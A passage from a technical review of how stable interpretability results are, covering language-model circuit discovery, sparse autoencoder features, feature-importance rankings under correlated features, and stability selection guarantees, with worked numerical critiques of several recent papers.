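Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. Of the eight results in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with a perfect score.

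That circuit contains a single connection. Its reported divergence from the full model's output probabilities is zero, yet its answer differs from the full model's on 8% of the prompts. These figures can't both be exactly right, so the one passing result needs checking.

The threshold is also much harder for some circuits to meet than for others. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, depending on the task and the settings. Suppose two circuits have three connections each:

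- If they share all three, their Jaccard similarity is 1.
- If they share two, it is 2/4, or 0.50.
- If they share one, it is 1/5, or 0.20.

When circuits have three connections, swapping one halves the score, so no value between 0.50 and 1 is possible. With 30 connections, one swap lowers the score only to 29/31, or 0.94. A set of 30-connection circuits can therefore average above 0.8 even if every pair differs by three swaps, while a set of three-connection circuits can average 0.8 only if at least 60% of the pairs are identical.

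Very large circuits have the opposite problem. Like very large clusters, they can overlap enough to pass by chance.

Differences in circuit size can also hide agreement. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from several versions of attribution patching on the same data, which tests between-method stability. For Llama on the indirect-object task, one version gave a circuit of 448 connections, and its similarity to a typical seven-connection circuit was 0.016. The larger circuit must contain all seven connections of the smaller one, because 7/448 is 0.016. Other low scores reflect real disagreement. For the instruction-tuned model on the same task, a nine-connection circuit and a six-connection circuit had a similarity of 0.071, which means they shared one connection.

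It would help to report the size of each circuit and how often each connection appears, as well as the average similarity. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, 464 connections appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher studying the mechanism could start with those seven.

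### Noise as the counterfactual

Méloux and colleagues also used noise on GPT-2 small, but to replace the corrupted prompt rather than to perturb the data. They added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. A connection's score is the effect of switching its signal from the clean value to the noisy one.

Changing the amplitude of this noise therefore changes what the test measures. Replacing Tom with Kim shows which connections carry information about who gives the ball. Weak noise instead shows which connections react when every word is slightly distorted, and strong noise shows which ones matter when the words are barely recognisable. The circuits found with weak and strong noise could differ and both be correct. Only disagreement between circuits found at the same amplitude is comparable to the instability under the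 bootstrap.

Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard similarity, its standard deviation divided by its mean, peaked near 0.2. Agreement wasn't necessarily lowest there, because the coefficient measures how much the similarity varies relative to its average. If every pair of circuits scored 0.3, the coefficient would be 0, but if half the pairs scored 0.2 and the other half 1, it would be 0.67, even though the average agreement would be twice as high. Near the peak, some draws of noise may lead to one circuit and some to another. The researchers recommend testing a range of amplitudes to find out whether a circuit depends on one of them.

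### Larger samples and prompt templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a design closer to collecting new data. For each task, they generated about 10,000 prompts and drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement. If they drew the subsamples independently, two would share only about 100 prompts, so the circuits would vary almost as much as circuits from fresh sets of 1,000.

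A bootstrap score applies to circuits based on all 10,000 prompts, while the score from the four subsamples applies to circuits based on 1,000. A circuit based on all 10,000 should be more stable, because the variance of each average score would be about a tenth as large.

Four subsamples also give only six pairs of circuits, and these pairs are not independent. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the average agreement less precisely than they would with 100 bootstrap samples, although their samples are more realistic.

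They used this test to compare EAP-IG with a new method that scores connections by conductance. Both methods move gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and record the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's signal by the average gradient. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step and adds up the results.

Suppose connection A's signal rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path and by 0.1 in the second. Each unit of signal adds one unit to the output in the first half and nothing in the second, where the gradient is 0. Connection B's signal rises steadily and adds 0.6 to the output in total. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change in signal, 1, by its average gradient, 0.5. The resulting score of 0.5 ranks A below B, although A added 0.9. Conductance gives A the correct score of 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove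 that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the order of their effects, while EAP-IG does not always do so.

The experiments used two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and matched the full model's behaviour about equally well.

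Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons separately for each prompt template, a sentence pattern with slots for names or nouns, because they had found that different templates lead to different circuits. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

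This matters for resampling because an average over mixed prompts combines the circuits. Suppose a data set has 100 prompts, half from each of two templates with separate circuits. Across bootstrap samples, the number of prompts from the first template varies with a standard deviation of five. Only a limited number of connections can be selected from the two circuits, so a sample with 57 prompts from the first template may favour that template's circuit. Resampling each template separately would show how much of the instability comes from changes in the mix of templates.

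The template result may be compatible with the average of 0.80 for paraphrases in the other study, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole data sets. If each data set contains a similar mix of wordings, the averaged circuits can agree well even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

Agreement of that kind would be little help in changing the model's behaviour on a particular prompt. In one case, Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs with a circuit they had found for another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

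### Circuits certified by deleting prompts

Random subsampling can also help build a more stable circuit, much as stability selection does for features. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) take 1,000 random subsamples, deleting each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and find a circuit from each. The final circuit includes a connection if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of these circuits, such as 90%. If a connection is absent from more than that share, the procedure certifies that it is not in the circuit. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves the connection out.

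The deletions make it possible to prove something about changes to the data. Suppose someone adds one prompt. A subsample leaves out the new prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and then the method sees the same data as before. One added prompt can therefore change a connection's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}$, and $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions can change it by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$. A connection with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority for up to

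$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

changes. This is nine when $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$.

The theorem states that a certified connection stays certified after $r$ changes, but the proof shows only that it keeps a majority. After nine changes, its share could fall from 91% to 54%. The procedure would then abstain, and the connection would drop out of the circuit.

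Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts per task. On the indirect-object task, with the settings above, the certified circuit needed 58% fewer connections than plain EAP-IG to answer every test prompt correctly. It still had about 4,200 connections, around 200 times as many as the GPT-2 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the same task. The reductions were 38% on a harder version of the task and 75% on Greater-Than, with stated guarantees covering between 42 and 59 changes.

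Those larger guarantees depend on a deletion probability of 0.99. With 100 prompts, the average subsample contains one prompt and 37% of subsamples contain none, so a connection can't appear in more than 85% of subsamples, the paper's lowest cut-off, unless the method selects it without any data. The software might skip empty subsamples, but then the formula would no longer apply as written. At 0.95, fewer than 1% of subsamples are empty, so the guarantee of nine changes doesn't have this problem.

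The extra computing time is small. In a test on an image classifier, finding 1,000 circuits from scratch took 1,007 seconds, and reusing stored scores cut this to 2.4 seconds.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A connection between two attention heads is hard to describe in words, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for more readable units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the language model's internal signals by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally represents one concept. The language model stays fixed, but the autoencoder needs training, so a stability test again involves refitting the autoencoder.

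Most of these tests change only the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each token, had less stable features than an older design that penalises activity.

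Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature in that run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, that 10% fell only to about 8%.

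Together, the unstable features covered much the same low-dimensional region in every run, so they were not just noise. However, each autoencoder divided that region into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A score based on matching individual features therefore misses some of what the runs share.

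They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the resulting features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. In this case, low stability was therefore a better warning sign than the description scores.

The percentage of stable features depends heavily on the settings and the definition of stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders per setting on the small model Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it reappeared in both other runs. About 64% were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and 3% with $k = 256$. With only two other runs, a feature that reappears 80% of the time has a 64% chance of counting as stable, but it would almost never meet the 95% cut-off in the larger study. Lim and colleagues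 also note that using the same data order probably made the features easier to match.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on random subsets of a language model's activations and matched the features one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference's when the autoencoder was trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% did when it was trained on 50 million. Even with the smaller amounts of data, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did.

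Paulo and Belrose found only 30% in common between runs on identical data, though with a different model and a larger dictionary, so a match of 29% doesn't mean that the missing data account for the other 71%. A second autoencoder, trained on the full 500 million tokens with a new seed, would provide the baseline.

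## Why interpretations change when predictions do not

Autoencoders can reconstruct a language model's activations about equally well and still have mostly different features. Models that make similar predictions can also rank features differently. In the 2025 study, for example, a linear SVM and logistic ridge made nearly the same predictions, but their top ten features were largely different. Training minimises prediction error, so it gives no reason to prefer one model's ranking over another's when both predict equally well.

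### Features that can stand in for each other

Suppose the hospital predicts how long patients will stay from two standardised features, past admissions and past days in hospital, which have a correlation of 0.95. The true coefficients are both 0.5, and the unexplained error has a variance of 1. These models all predict almost equally well:

| Model | Past admissions | Past days | Mean squared error |
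|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.001 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.001 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.025 |

Models A and B rank the features in opposite orders, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.998. Their expected errors are identical, so even an unlimited test set couldn't show which is better.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, give a standard formula for how uncertain the gap between two such coefficients is. With $n$ observations, error variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, any unbiased estimate satisfies

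$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

Least squares reaches this limit in large samples. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 20 times what it would be for uncorrelated features, so the comparison loses as much precision as it would from throwing away 95% of the patients. The correlation doesn't make the predictions worse, because estimating two coefficients adds about $2\sigma^2/n$ to the prediction error whatever the correlation.

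Small samples make this worse. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.55 and 0.45, so past admissions should come first. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a fresh sample reverses the order this often:

| Patients | Added prediction error | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 16% | 33% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | under 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |

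With 200 patients and a correlation of 0.95, the model predicts almost as well as possible, but the order of its two features is nearly random. A small sample can reverse the order even without correlation, as the first column of reversals shows.

Checking pairs of features for high correlations doesn't find every case of redundancy. If one feature is the sum of ten independent features with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, although the ten together determine it completely.

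### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Breiman's 2001 essay called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. In the two-feature example, if the margin is 1% and the coefficients must add up to 1, the coefficient of past admissions can be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82. If the features were uncorrelated, it could only be between 0.43 and 0.57.

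The learning algorithm affects which of these models the analyst gets. Ridge regression tends to share the weight between correlated features, while the lasso often keeps one and drops the other. A decision tree typically picks one of them for an early split. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Local MDI+* that this inflates the chosen feature's importance and deflates the others'. Their method fits a penalised linear model to the tree's splits and the original features. They report that it ranks features more consistently across random seeds than SHAP or LIME, another popular way to explain single predictions.

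Boosting can widen the gap in importance, because once the first trees have used past admissions, past days has little left to explain. For an idealised version of boosting, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the feature used first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The formula greatly overstates the effect in their XGBoost simulations, where the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

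A random forest trains its trees independently. If two features are equally useful, each will lead in about half the trees, and in a forest of 100 trees the split will usually be between 40–60 and 60–40. Their importance scores will therefore be similar, but which one ranks first will still depend on chance.

Forests also consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so a split can use past days when past admissions isn't in the subset. This is a form of feature bagging, training the parts of an ensemble on random subsets of the features. In *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, Ma and Sun (2026) prove that feature bagging can make predictions less sensitive to the removal of a feature. They measure "feature instability" by removing one feature at a time, retraining, and averaging the squared changes in the predictions.

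A feature ranking can be unstable even when feature instability is low. In the two-feature example with equal true coefficients, removing past admissions changes the predictions by a mean square of only 0.024, because past days is correlated with it and makes up for most of the loss. If the features were uncorrelated, the change would be 0.25, about ten times as large, yet the ranking would be much more certain.

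The choice between equally good models can matter to the people affected by their predictions. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on the model.

### Random seeds

In a random forest, the seed determines which observations each tree trains on and which features it can use at each split. Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, compared the effects of changing the seed and changing the data on a method that selects features one at a time. At each step, the method tries adding each remaining candidate in turn, trains a forest of 40 shallow trees for each, and measures how much the candidate raises the predicted probability of the correct class. The prediction for each observation uses only the trees that didn't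 train on it.

There are two versions of this score. Net gain averages all the changes in probability, while Oh's proposed TOP-Gain counts decreases as zero. On six datasets, Oh scored the candidates 20 times with different seeds on the same data, and 20 times on random 80% subsamples. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of runs:

| Score and measure of agreement | New seeds | New subsamples |
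|---|---|---|
| Net gain, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| TOP-Gain, rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Net gain, top five | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| TOP-Gain, top five | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Net gain, same best candidate | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| TOP-Gain, same best candidate | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Changing the seed alone reduced the rank correlation about as much as removing a fifth of the data did. The subsample results probably also include some of the forest's own randomness, because even with a fixed seed, the same random numbers select different observations once the dataset changes. Much of the disagreement between subsamples may therefore come from the small forests rather than from the data.

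More trees reduce this kind of noise. Across 26 datasets, Oh found that going from 40 trees to 160 raised the stability of the selected features, measured by Nogueira and colleagues' $\hat\Phi$, from 0.51 to 0.62. The accuracy of classifiers trained on those features hardly changed. An analyst who adds trees only until accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the selection is stable.

### Cut-offs

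With a cut-off such as "top ten", tiny changes in importance scores can change which features make the list. Suppose the features in tenth and eleventh place have scores of 0.0301 and 0.0299. If the first score falls by 1% and the second rises by 1%, the two features swap places. The Jaccard similarity between the old and new top-ten lists is then 9/11, or 0.82, while their average overlap (AO) is 0.99.

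A list of top-ranked features is less stable when many features have similar scores near the cut-off. Suppose six genes always rank at the top, so that a top-six list never changes, and another 40 are equally unimportant. In a top-ten list, the last four places go to random genes from the other 40, and the average Jaccard similarity between lists drops to 0.47. Reporting the scores and how much they vary would be more informative, as would putting the cut-off where there is a large gap between scores.

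One method's ranking can be more stable overall than another's while its top candidate is less stable. In Oh's experiment with subsamples, TOP-Gain ranked the candidates more consistently than net gain did, but it put the same candidate first less often.

### An impossibility argument

Caraker and colleagues argue that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once if models disagree about the order of two features. They define the properties as follows:

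- *Faithful*: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance score.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Now assume that two good models disagree. Model A gives past admissions a higher score than past days, and model B does the opposite. The proof takes four steps:

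1. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. Suppose it is past admissions.
2. A stable ranking must then put past admissions first for model B as well.
3. A ranking that is faithful to model B must put past days first.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. If the ranking had put past days first in step 1, the same contradiction would arise with model A.

Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to confirm that the argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. This doesn't show that two good models will disagree about a given pair of features, which depends on the data and the algorithm.

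The proof works for any two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, regardless of the models' accuracy or the correlation between the features. Correlation matters because it makes it easy to find good models that rank features in opposite orders, like A and B in the first table.

The definition of stability is also very strict. A ranking that held for 999,999 models and failed for one would count as unstable. The theorem therefore rules out perfect stability for such pairs, but it does not show how often their order changes. An analyst who needs an order that holds in 95% of refits may still be able to get one.

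Caraker and colleagues' stronger claim, that ranking correlated features is a "coin flip", applies when two features are exactly interchangeable. Swapping them in any model then gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking, and an algorithm that treats them alike is equally likely to produce either ranking. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid this, but that seems wrong. Two uncorrelated features with equal effects are just as interchangeable, so their order would also reverse half the time in new samples.

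Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, and it isn't clear from the paper how different two features must be for their order to be stable. In two simulations with the same correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.2 between the coefficients, the order reversed 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, they checked which feature each model ranked higher, and called the pair unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

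The paper's introduction describes this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of the datasets, but the survey doesn't show that. An unstable pair could be the features ranked 40th and 41st. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, so they have more chances to contain an unstable one.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound on the share of datasets with an unstable pair, because 20 models can fail to reveal one. They put the chance of detecting an unstable pair at 60% in one place and 32% in another. But a mostly stable pair can also be counted as unstable by chance. A pair counts as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagree with the majority. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has an 8% chance of meeting this condition. Among 30 such pairs that vary independently, the chance that at least one does is about 90%. The true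 share could therefore be lower than 68%.

Correlation alone doesn't make the importance order of two features unstable. On loan data from Lending Club, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important. In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, two measures of tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98 switched order 48% of the time, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance switched only 2% of the time.

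### Separating seeds, training data and explained observations

An analyst can vary the seed, the training data or the observations being explained while keeping the other two fixed. To vary the training data, the analyst trains on different subsamples, averaging over several seeds for each one if the algorithm uses random numbers. To vary the observations, the analyst computes one model's importance scores on different groups of them, without retraining the model.

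A crossed design varies the training data, the seed and the group being explained together. For example, ten subsamples with ten seeds each give 100 models, and the analyst can explain each model on several groups. Suppose the gap between two features' scores has a variance of 4 across seeds on the same subsample, and the average gap over ten seeds has a variance of 1.4 across subsamples. The seeds contribute 4/10 = 0.4 of that 1.4, which leaves 1.0 for the training data. If each subsample contains 70% of the data, the jackknife correction raises the 1.0 to about 2.3 for fresh samples of full size. Seeds would then account for more of the variation than the data. Averaging over models with different seeds would reduce the seeds' share but not the 2.3 from the data.

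Caraker and colleagues tried several settings on the breast cancer data, which has 30 features and therefore 435 pairs. For each setting they trained 50 XGBoost models and counted the pairs whose order changed more than 10% of the time:

| What changed between models | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Seed, training data and test set | 162 (37%) |
| Seed, with training data and test set fixed | 102 (23%) |
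| Seed, with training data fixed, in a separate experiment | 67 (15%) |
| Training data, using 80% subsamples and a fixed seed | 45 (10%) |

They attribute the drop from 37% to 23% to fixing the test set, on which they computed the SHAP values. But they also trained all the models in the second setting on the same data. The drop could come from either change or both, so it doesn't show how much the choice of explained observations matters.

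They also infer that about 63% of the instability comes from randomness in training, since 102 is 63% of 162. This doesn't follow, because these numbers count the pairs above a cut-off and don't measure how unstable each pair is. A pair whose order changes 11% of the time in one setting and 9% in the other falls below the cut-off and is no longer counted, although almost all of its instability remains.

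The last two rows are weak evidence that seeds matter more than training data, because 80% subsamples vary less than fresh full-size samples would. For a simple average, they produce only a quarter of the variance. The two seed-only experiments also gave quite different counts, 102 and 67, so some other setting probably differed between them.

Approximate explanation methods add noise of their own. Caraker and colleagues took one fixed neural network and repeatedly computed approximate SHAP values, which depend on a random set of background observations that fill in for missing features. They found that 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background observations and 4% with 200. When they compared 20 networks trained with different seeds, 87% were unstable, so the approximation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

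### Averaging over models

Since a complete ranking can't be both faithful and stable when models disagree, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over them, and allows ties. For two features, let $\bar D$ be the average difference between their scores and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. The features are tied if

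$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96.$$

In simulations with groups of correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals within a group from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging worked less well for the two measures of cell size in the breast cancer data, which still reversed order 29.8% of the time with 25 models.

The reported rate of zero with 50 models isn't evidence that the order had settled, because the experiment had only 50 models in total and so only one possible average. The average difference for this pair was about 0.15 standard deviations, so by Caraker and colleagues' formula, separate sets of 50 models should still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

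Two tied features may also differ in importance. For the same pair, $Z$ would be about 1.1 with 50 models, which is a tie, but it would pass 1.96 with about 170 models. An analyst who trains enough models will put almost any pair in order, however small the difference. Reporting the size of the difference alongside the tie would therefore help.

The short code example in the paper trains 25 XGBoost models that differ only in their seed and leaves the other settings at their defaults. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, and Caraker and colleagues note that all seeds then give the same model. To get models that differ, an analyst has to turn on random sampling of rows or columns, or train each model on a different subsample.

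Averaging over more models, like running more splits, cannot make up for a limited sample. If past days happens to matter more among the hospital's 1,000 patients, the average over enough models will rank it first every time, even if past admissions matters more in the population.

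## What a stability score says about truth

Even if past admissions rank first in every replicate, the hospital can't be sure that they matter most. Allen and colleagues state the usual view that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable discovery. Stability is clearly not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary needs qualifying, because an unstable result can still be true.

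### Why instability counts against a result

The argument that stability is necessary has three premises:

1. A reliable interpretation is close to the truth about the population the patients come from.
2. That truth stays the same when the analyst drops some of the patients.
3. Two interpretations that are far apart can't both be close to the same truth.

If a method's replicates disagree strongly, many of them must therefore be wrong. For average overlap (AO), the triangle inequality turns this into an exact limit. The distance between two rankings, measured as 1 − AO, is at most the sum of their distances from the true ranking. Averaging over all pairs of replicates gives

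$$\text{average AO with the true ranking} \le \frac{1 + \text{stability}}{2}.$$

Logistic ridge had a stability of 0.224 on the DNase data, so its AO with the true ranking can't average more than 0.61, whatever that ranking is. On PANCAN, with a stability of 0.806, the upper limit is 0.90. Stability gives no useful lower limit, since rankings with a stability of 1 could all be completely wrong. The same formula holds for Jaccard similarity, but not for the top-$k$ Kendall distance, which violates the triangle inequality.

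The same limit applies to rankings from different methods. The linear SVM and logistic ridge had an AO of 0.34 with each other. If both should recover the same ranking, their AOs with that ranking can average at most 0.67. Comparing methods can therefore reveal an error that one method repeats in every replicate.

However, the formula limits the accuracy of the replicates, not of the final result. A model trained on all the data may do better than models trained on 70% of it, and combining replicates can help too. Suppose the most important feature ranks first in 40% of replicates, and six others rank first in 10% each. Two replicates agree on the top feature only 22% of the time, but the feature that ranks first most often is the correct one. Instability is a good reason to distrust any single fit, but it doesn't prove that a result is false.

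### Stable but wrong

Allen and colleagues give a more realistic example than the script that lists features alphabetically. In their example, a linear model fits the data badly and selects the same misleading features every time.

Suppose that very low and very high blood pressure both lengthen a hospital stay. Let blood pressure $b$ and age $a$ be standardised, normally distributed and independent, and let the length of stay be $b^2 + 0.5a$ plus an error with a variance of 1. Blood pressure then contributes 2 to the variance in length of stay, and age only 0.25. But a straight line can't represent a U-shaped relationship, so a linear model gives blood pressure a coefficient near 0 and age a coefficient near 0.5. With 1,000 patients, age ranks first in almost every replicate. More patients would make this ranking more stable but no more accurate. Adding noise to the features can also make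 every replicate produce the same wrong ranking.

A stable result can be wrong even when a linear model is correct. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 200 observations of 200 features, where the outcome was $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. A third feature, $x_3$, did not affect the outcome but had correlation $\rho$ with both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which were uncorrelated with each other. When $\rho$ was above 0.5, the lasso always included $x_3$.

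For example, when $\rho = 0.6$, the covariance with the outcome is 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for $x_3$. As the penalty falls, the lasso first selects the feature most strongly related to the outcome, which is $x_3$ in a large sample. Once $x_3$ enters, it keeps a small coefficient at every lower penalty, even with unlimited data. Dropping observations at random doesn't change this, because the correlations are much the same in every subsample.

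To fix this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann perturb the algorithm as well. Their randomised lasso gives each feature a randomly chosen penalty in each run. If the penalty on $x_3$ is twice the penalty on the other two, $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter the model first and leave nothing for $x_3$ to explain. In the simulation, the randomised lasso still selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly every time, but selected $x_3$ much less often.

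Clusters can be stable and wrong too. Single linkage's clusters of the Tetragonula bees had a stability of 0.993 but an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.472 with the true species. Gan and colleagues describe such results as "consistently incorrect". K-means and hierarchical clustering had a stability of about 0.8 and an accuracy of about 0.5 on the Tetragonula and Iris data. On the TCGA breast cancer data, clusters from two-dimensional maps were moderately stable, although their accuracy was 0 for every method. These accuracy scores measure only agreement with the known classes. A stable clustering that doesn't match those classes could reflect some other real division, such as where the bees came from, but the stability score can't show whether it does.

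### True but unstable

Instability can hide features that matter. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for the lasso in a simple case. The outcome depends strongly on a hidden quantity $Z$ and less strongly on an observed feature. In place of $Z$, the analyst has two equally good proxies, each equal to $Z$ plus a little noise.

In large samples, the lasso nearly always selects one of the two proxies first, with equal probability, and the weaker feature second. The other proxy comes later because the first already carries almost all of its information. If the lasso keeps two features, it therefore selects the weaker feature nearly every time and each proxy about half the time on average. A rule that keeps features selected at least 90% of the time would drop both proxies and keep the weaker feature.

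They also ran a simulation with 200 observations and 100 features: ten proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$, ten features with weaker effects, and 80 irrelevant ones. Each proxy was more useful for prediction than any feature that wasn't a proxy, but in the example they show, the lasso selected the proxies less often than many of the weaker features. Over 1,000 simulations, models built from the most frequently selected features predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

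The hospital could instead state the finding for the group, claiming that a patient's hospital history matters rather than that past admissions do. Faletto and Bien score a group by the share of subsamples in which the lasso selects at least one of its members. If the lasso always selects exactly one of the ten proxies, their selection frequencies average 10%, but the group's frequency is 100%.

They then replace the group with a weighted average of its members, which can predict better than any single member. If the ten proxies have independent errors, a simple average raises the correlation with $Z$ from 0.90 to 0.99.

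This reply preserves most of the claim that stability is necessary. The data support the stable finding that hospital history matters, but they don't show which measure of it matters most, and the ranking of those measures is unstable.

The analyst should define the groups before looking at the selection frequencies and allow for the size of each group. Suppose the lasso selects each irrelevant feature in 3% of subsamples, independently of the others. It then selects at least one feature from a group of ten irrelevant features in 26% of subsamples, and at least one from a group of 100 in 95%.

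### When repetition gives a guarantee

An ordinary stability score doesn't limit the number of errors. Stability selection does, under certain assumptions. Let $q$ be the average number of features, out of $p$, that the method selects in a half-sample, and let $\pi$ be the selection frequency that a feature needs to make the final list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 half-samples sufficient in practice. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant features in the final list, and $\pi$ is above 1/2, they prove that

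$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

The theorem requires independent observations and two further assumptions:

- **Exchangeability.** The selection method treats all the irrelevant features alike, so none of them has a better chance of selection than the others.
- **No worse than guessing.** The method selects relevant features at least as readily as a random choice would.

With $p = 1{,}000$, $q = 30$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the limit is $900/(0.8 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 1.1 false selections. The proof is short enough to follow with these numbers:

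1. Under the two assumptions, each irrelevant feature has at most a 30/1,000 = 0.03 chance of selection in a half-sample.
2. The two halves of a split have no observations in common, so they are independent. The chance that both select the feature is at most $0.03^2 = 0.0009$.
3. If a feature has a selection frequency of 90%, it is missing from 10% of the half-samples. It can therefore be missing from one or both halves in at most 20% of the splits, so both halves select it in at least 80%.
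4. The share of splits in which both halves select the feature averages at most 0.0009 over possible datasets. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0009/0.8, or about 0.0011.
5. With at most 1,000 irrelevant features, the expected number of false selections is at most about 1.1.

By comparison, a single half-sample could give 30 false selections.

Step 2 requires halves that don't overlap. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that larger subsamples would require a different bound. This guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the 70% splits in the 2025 study, even for features that rank in the top ten in 90% of those splits.

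The bound also limits the expected number of false selections, not their share of the list. An average of 1.1 errors may be acceptable in a list of 20 features but not in a list of two. To keep the chance of any false selection below 5%, the analyst in this example would have to reduce $q$ from 30 to 6. The bound doesn't guarantee that the list will contain the relevant features, either, since even an empty list satisfies it. Allen and colleagues add that the final features may not match those of any single lasso fit, which makes the list harder to interpret as one model.

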